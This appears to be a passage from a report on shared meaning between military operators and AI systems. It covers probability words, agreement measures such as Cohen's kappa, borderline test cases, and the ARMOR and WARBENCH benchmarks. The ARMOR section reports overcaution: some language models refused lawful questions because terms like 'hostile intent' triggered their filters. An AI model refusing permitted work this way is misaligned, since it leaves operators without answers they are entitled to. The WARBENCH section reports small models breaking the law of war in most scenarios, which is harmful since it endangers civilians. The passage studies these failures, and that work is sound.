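*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several other organisations' lists. "Likely" means 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel. An 85% chance of attack is "very likely" in an American report but "likely" in a NATO one. A coalition machine would need to identify whose scale the writer was using, just as it needs to identify which country's version of "hostile intent" applies.

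### Whether a published scale helps

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers understand the words as the directive intends. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half from Australia. Each person read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant.

The researchers split the participants into four groups. One saw only the words. Another could click a link to the full table of ranges, and a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase. The last group saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

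Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total width the two ranges covered. Mandel and Irwin objected that this penalizes precise readers. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is inside the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin rescored the data by the share of the reader's range that lies inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%. They also handled missing and contradictory answers differently.

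| What readers saw | Overlap, original scoring | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's scoring | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in the sentence | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Printing the range beside the word helped far more than publishing a table. The table helped only a little, partly because people often did not look at it. Just 47% of those with the link clicked on it, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. But even among people who opened the table at least once, the overlap under the original scoring was only 44%.

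Both scoring methods support that conclusion, but the same readers score 32% with one and 51% with the other, so their understanding of the words can look either very poor or mediocre. Anyone testing agreement between an operator and a machine should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

A control-room display could follow the same approach by showing "fast-moving (closing at 250 m/s or more)" beside a track, so that the operator doesn't have to remember the definition. Mandel and Irwin warn that a reader may take "likely (55–80%)" as the analyst's estimate for this event, when the range only defines the word. An operator might similarly read "250" as the aircraft's measured speed. The display should therefore show both the threshold and the measured speed, each with its own label.

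Wintle and colleagues also found that people interpreted "unlikely" and "very unlikely" less consistently than "likely" and "very likely". If the same is true of threat terms, "not hostile" will cause more misunderstanding than "hostile", and designers should define it just as carefully. A machine may report "not hostile" because it has evidence of a harmless purpose, or only because it has found no evidence of a hostile one.

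### People compared with language models

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 probability expressions to 19 language models, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers almost exactly matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

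The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The human average is misleading because one group of people takes "possible" to mean a chance near zero and another takes it to mean nearly 50%, so no single number could match both. An operator and a machine should avoid the word, or at least not use it to describe an attack.

The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most of the other words. So when a machine labels an attack "unlikely", the operator will tend to assume a smaller chance than the machine assigns to that word. Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more self-consistent but increased the differences between them. A machine's fluent explanation of "likely" is therefore poor evidence that another machine, or the operator, uses the word the same way.

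Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number on average. Mistral 7B, a small model, was off by 27 points. Answering "50" every time would be off by 25, and three other models also did worse than that. Small models appeal to armed forces because they can run on a vehicle without a data link, so the model nearest the operator may be the one that uses words least consistently.

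The same check would work for threat words. An engineer could show a machine a track moving at 230 metres per second, record the label it chooses, and later ask it which speeds that label covers. If the answer excludes 230, the machine doesn't have a single consistent definition to share.

A machine's existing assessment of a situation can also change how it interprets a word. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) compared language models with 94 people, who estimated what a named speaker meant by expressions such as "unlikely". According to a summary by Petridis and colleagues, models assigned the same word a higher probability when they judged the speaker's statement to be true. People did this too, but much less. If a machine has already assessed an aircraft as suspicious, it may therefore take an operator's "probably hostile" as stronger than the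 operator intended.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected an average of 336 human ratings of how much confidence each of 115 expressions conveys. They used these ratings to interpret the words that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 attached to their answers. If the models used words like "likely" as people do, answers with more confident words should have been right more often. This usually held to some degree, but for GPT-4o on one set of school mathematics problems, the ratings did worse than chance at predicting which answers were right.

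One solution is to use the model's record to learn what probability each word represents. If a model labels 100 predictions "likely" and 85 are right, its "likely" should count as roughly 85%. An operator could use a table of these probabilities to interpret a machine's warnings, if somebody has checked enough of them. Checking is feasible for "this is probably an airliner", since the aircraft's identity usually becomes known, but much less feasible for "this boat probably intends to attack", since crews often never learn the boat's intent.

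### Measuring agreement on a threat word

Suppose an operator and a machine label 100 recorded tracks separately.

| | Machine: fast | Machine: not fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: fast | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Operator: not fast | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 80 tracks, so their raw agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The operator labels 55% of the tracks "fast" and the machine labels 45% "fast". If they chose labels at random at those rates, both would choose "fast" for $0.55 \times 0.45$ of the tracks and "not fast" for $0.45 \times 0.55$, so they would agree on 49.5% of the tracks.

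Cohen's kappa, named after the American psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. With raw agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.495}{1 - 0.495} \approx 0.60.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the partners achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over chance. The estimate is rough because it uses only 100 tracks, and the true kappa could plausibly lie between 0.45 and 0.76.

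The correction matters most when a label is rare. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tracks, both partners call 5 hostile, the operator alone calls another 10 hostile, and the machine alone calls a different 10 hostile. They agree on 980 tracks, or 98%, but on only 5 of the 25 that either partner called hostile. Kappa is only 0.32, because two partners who rarely call a track hostile will agree on nearly all tracks by chance.

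The partners should look at the disagreements themselves, because kappa doesn't show what to fix. In the table, 15 of the 20 disagreements are tracks that only the operator called fast. Random slips would probably be more evenly split, so the operator seems to use the word more broadly than the machine does. Suppose 12 of those 15 are crossing aircraft, which have a low closing speed. The commander could then add a rule that counts such aircraft as fast. If the machine's other labels stayed the same, agreement would rise to 92% and kappa to 0.84. The partners would still need to retest on new tracks, because the rule might also label as fast some crossing aircraft that both had correctly called slow.

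The operator and the machine may disagree because their sensors give them different information rather than because they understand the term differently. They should therefore take the test twice, first using the same recorded data, then with the operator using the ordinary display and the machine using its own sensors. If agreement falls from 95% in the first round to 80% in the second, rewriting the definition will not recover most of the lost agreement.

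The operator should also label some tracks again a week later without seeing the earlier answers. Operators who agree with their own labels only 85% of the time can't reasonably expect a machine to match them much more often. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that individuals interpret probability words consistently but differ from each other, though other studies found that one person's reading can change with the context.

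### Why tests need more borderline cases

Random samples of ordinary traffic contain few difficult cases. Suppose 5% of tracks are borderline, and the partners agree on 99% of the clear tracks but only 60% of the borderline ones. Their overall agreement is 97%, which hides how often they disagree on borderline tracks. A random test of 200 tracks would include about ten borderline ones, too few to measure agreement on them reliably, because the partners might by chance agree on as few as three or as many as nine.

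A test with 100 clear tracks and 100 borderline ones would put agreement on the borderline tracks between 50% and 70%. Overall agreement would be about 80%, which understates how often the partners agree in daily work. Testers should therefore report the two groups separately and, if they want an overall figure, weight them by how common each is in daily work. A kappa from a test with many borderline cases also can't be compared with one from ordinary traffic.

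Borderline cases may also be more common in a war than in the recordings, because an enemy who knows the threshold can stay just short of it.

Testers first have to find the borderline cases. For "fast-moving", they can choose speeds near the threshold, crossing aircraft, and tracks with missing readings. "Hostile intent" can't be measured on a single scale. *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, by Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, describes "cluster concepts", which have clear examples, clear non-examples and many borderline cases on which even experts disagree. Their example is the word "task", whose limits they could not fully agree on, although they specialize in machine teaching. To find borderline cases of "hostile intent", a tester could show a set of encounters to a dozen experienced officers and keep the encounters they disagree about.

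Pairs of cases that differ in one detail are especially informative. For example, in both versions of a case, a boat approaches at 15 metres per second and ignores the radio, but in the second it also has fishing nets over the side. If the operator changes the label and the machine doesn't, the nets affect only the operator's judgement. Testers should also let both partners answer "cannot tell", so that forced guesses aren't mistaken for firm opinions.

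### Agreement on a wrong answer

A human and a machine can agree and both be wrong. The Patriot crew accepted their computer's incorrect label for the British Tornado, which would have passed a test that measured only agreement.

An operator who sees the machine's label first may adopt it, which raises kappa even though neither partner has learned anything. In a test, the operator should therefore commit to an answer before the machine's label appears.

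Measuring correctness requires a separate reference. For "fast-moving", that can be the commander's ruling on each track, because the commander decides what the word covers. If the commander rules that 10 of the 40 tracks that both partners called fast are not fast, the partners still agree on 80 tracks, but their shared meaning matches the commander's on only 70.

The reference for "hostile intent" is what the people on the boat were planning. Real encounters seldom reveal this, but exercises can, because the role players know their orders. An exercise still measures only how well the partners detect hostile acts its designers imagined.

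### ARMOR 2025 and knowledge of the rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on US military rules with 519 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories. Three families of language models drafted the questions from passages in the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on the rules of engagement, and the military's ethics regulation. People then checked the questions. Average accuracy across the categories ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

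These good results matter because a machine cannot apply a rule it hasn't learned. In the same benchmark, however, several models refused to answer a few lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" or "hostile intent" triggered their safety filters. The highest refusal rate was only 1.7%, but this is still a practical problem, because an operator would notice if a machine partner didn't answer a question containing one of these terms.

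The scores provide little information about vague cases because the method excluded them. Johns and colleagues required each correct answer to follow unambiguously from the source passage. Several reviewers independently checked a subset of the questions, and the team removed any that the reviewers disagreed on. This is sensible for an exam, which needs an answer key. But a test of shared meaning would keep questions that informed reviewers disagree on, because they are the closest thing to borderline cases.

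One of the published sample questions shows the difference. In it, a unit has already identified hostile intent, and the task is to say how much force the unit may use in self-defence. The correct answer is that the force may exceed the means and intensity of the threat, but its nature, duration and scope may not exceed what the situation requires. A model can learn this rule from the text. The question doesn't test the harder judgement of whether the approaching people show hostile intent at all, because the premise already includes it.

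Johns and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not include uncertain sensor data or deception, and that a high score is not evidence of readiness for autonomous use. They also find that models are worse at weighing competing values than at recognising stated facts. Much stronger models have appeared since the tests, and they may well score close to 100%. The benchmark would then be too easy for them, and how they handle borderline cases would still be unknown.

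*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions in which vague words cause trouble. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, each annotated by military law experts. Some versions removed 20% to 80% of the tactical information or added contradictory reports. The models performed much worse with less information, and small models designed to run on local hardware broke the law in nearly 70% of cases. Asking models to reason step by step reduced violations. But *WARBENCH* scores models against a legal answer and does not compare them with an operator looking at the same scene.

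A test of shared meaning could reuse the questions that ARMOR's reviewers disputed but score the answers differently. Suppose ten military lawyers read a description of a boat's approach, and six say it shows hostile intent while four say it doesn't. A machine that answers "yes" with complete confidence doesn't reflect how close the question is. If it instead reports a close call and names the fact on which the answer depends, the operator has something to check. Testers could score the machine by how close its stated confidence comes to 60%, and by whether the fact it names is one that divided the lawyers.
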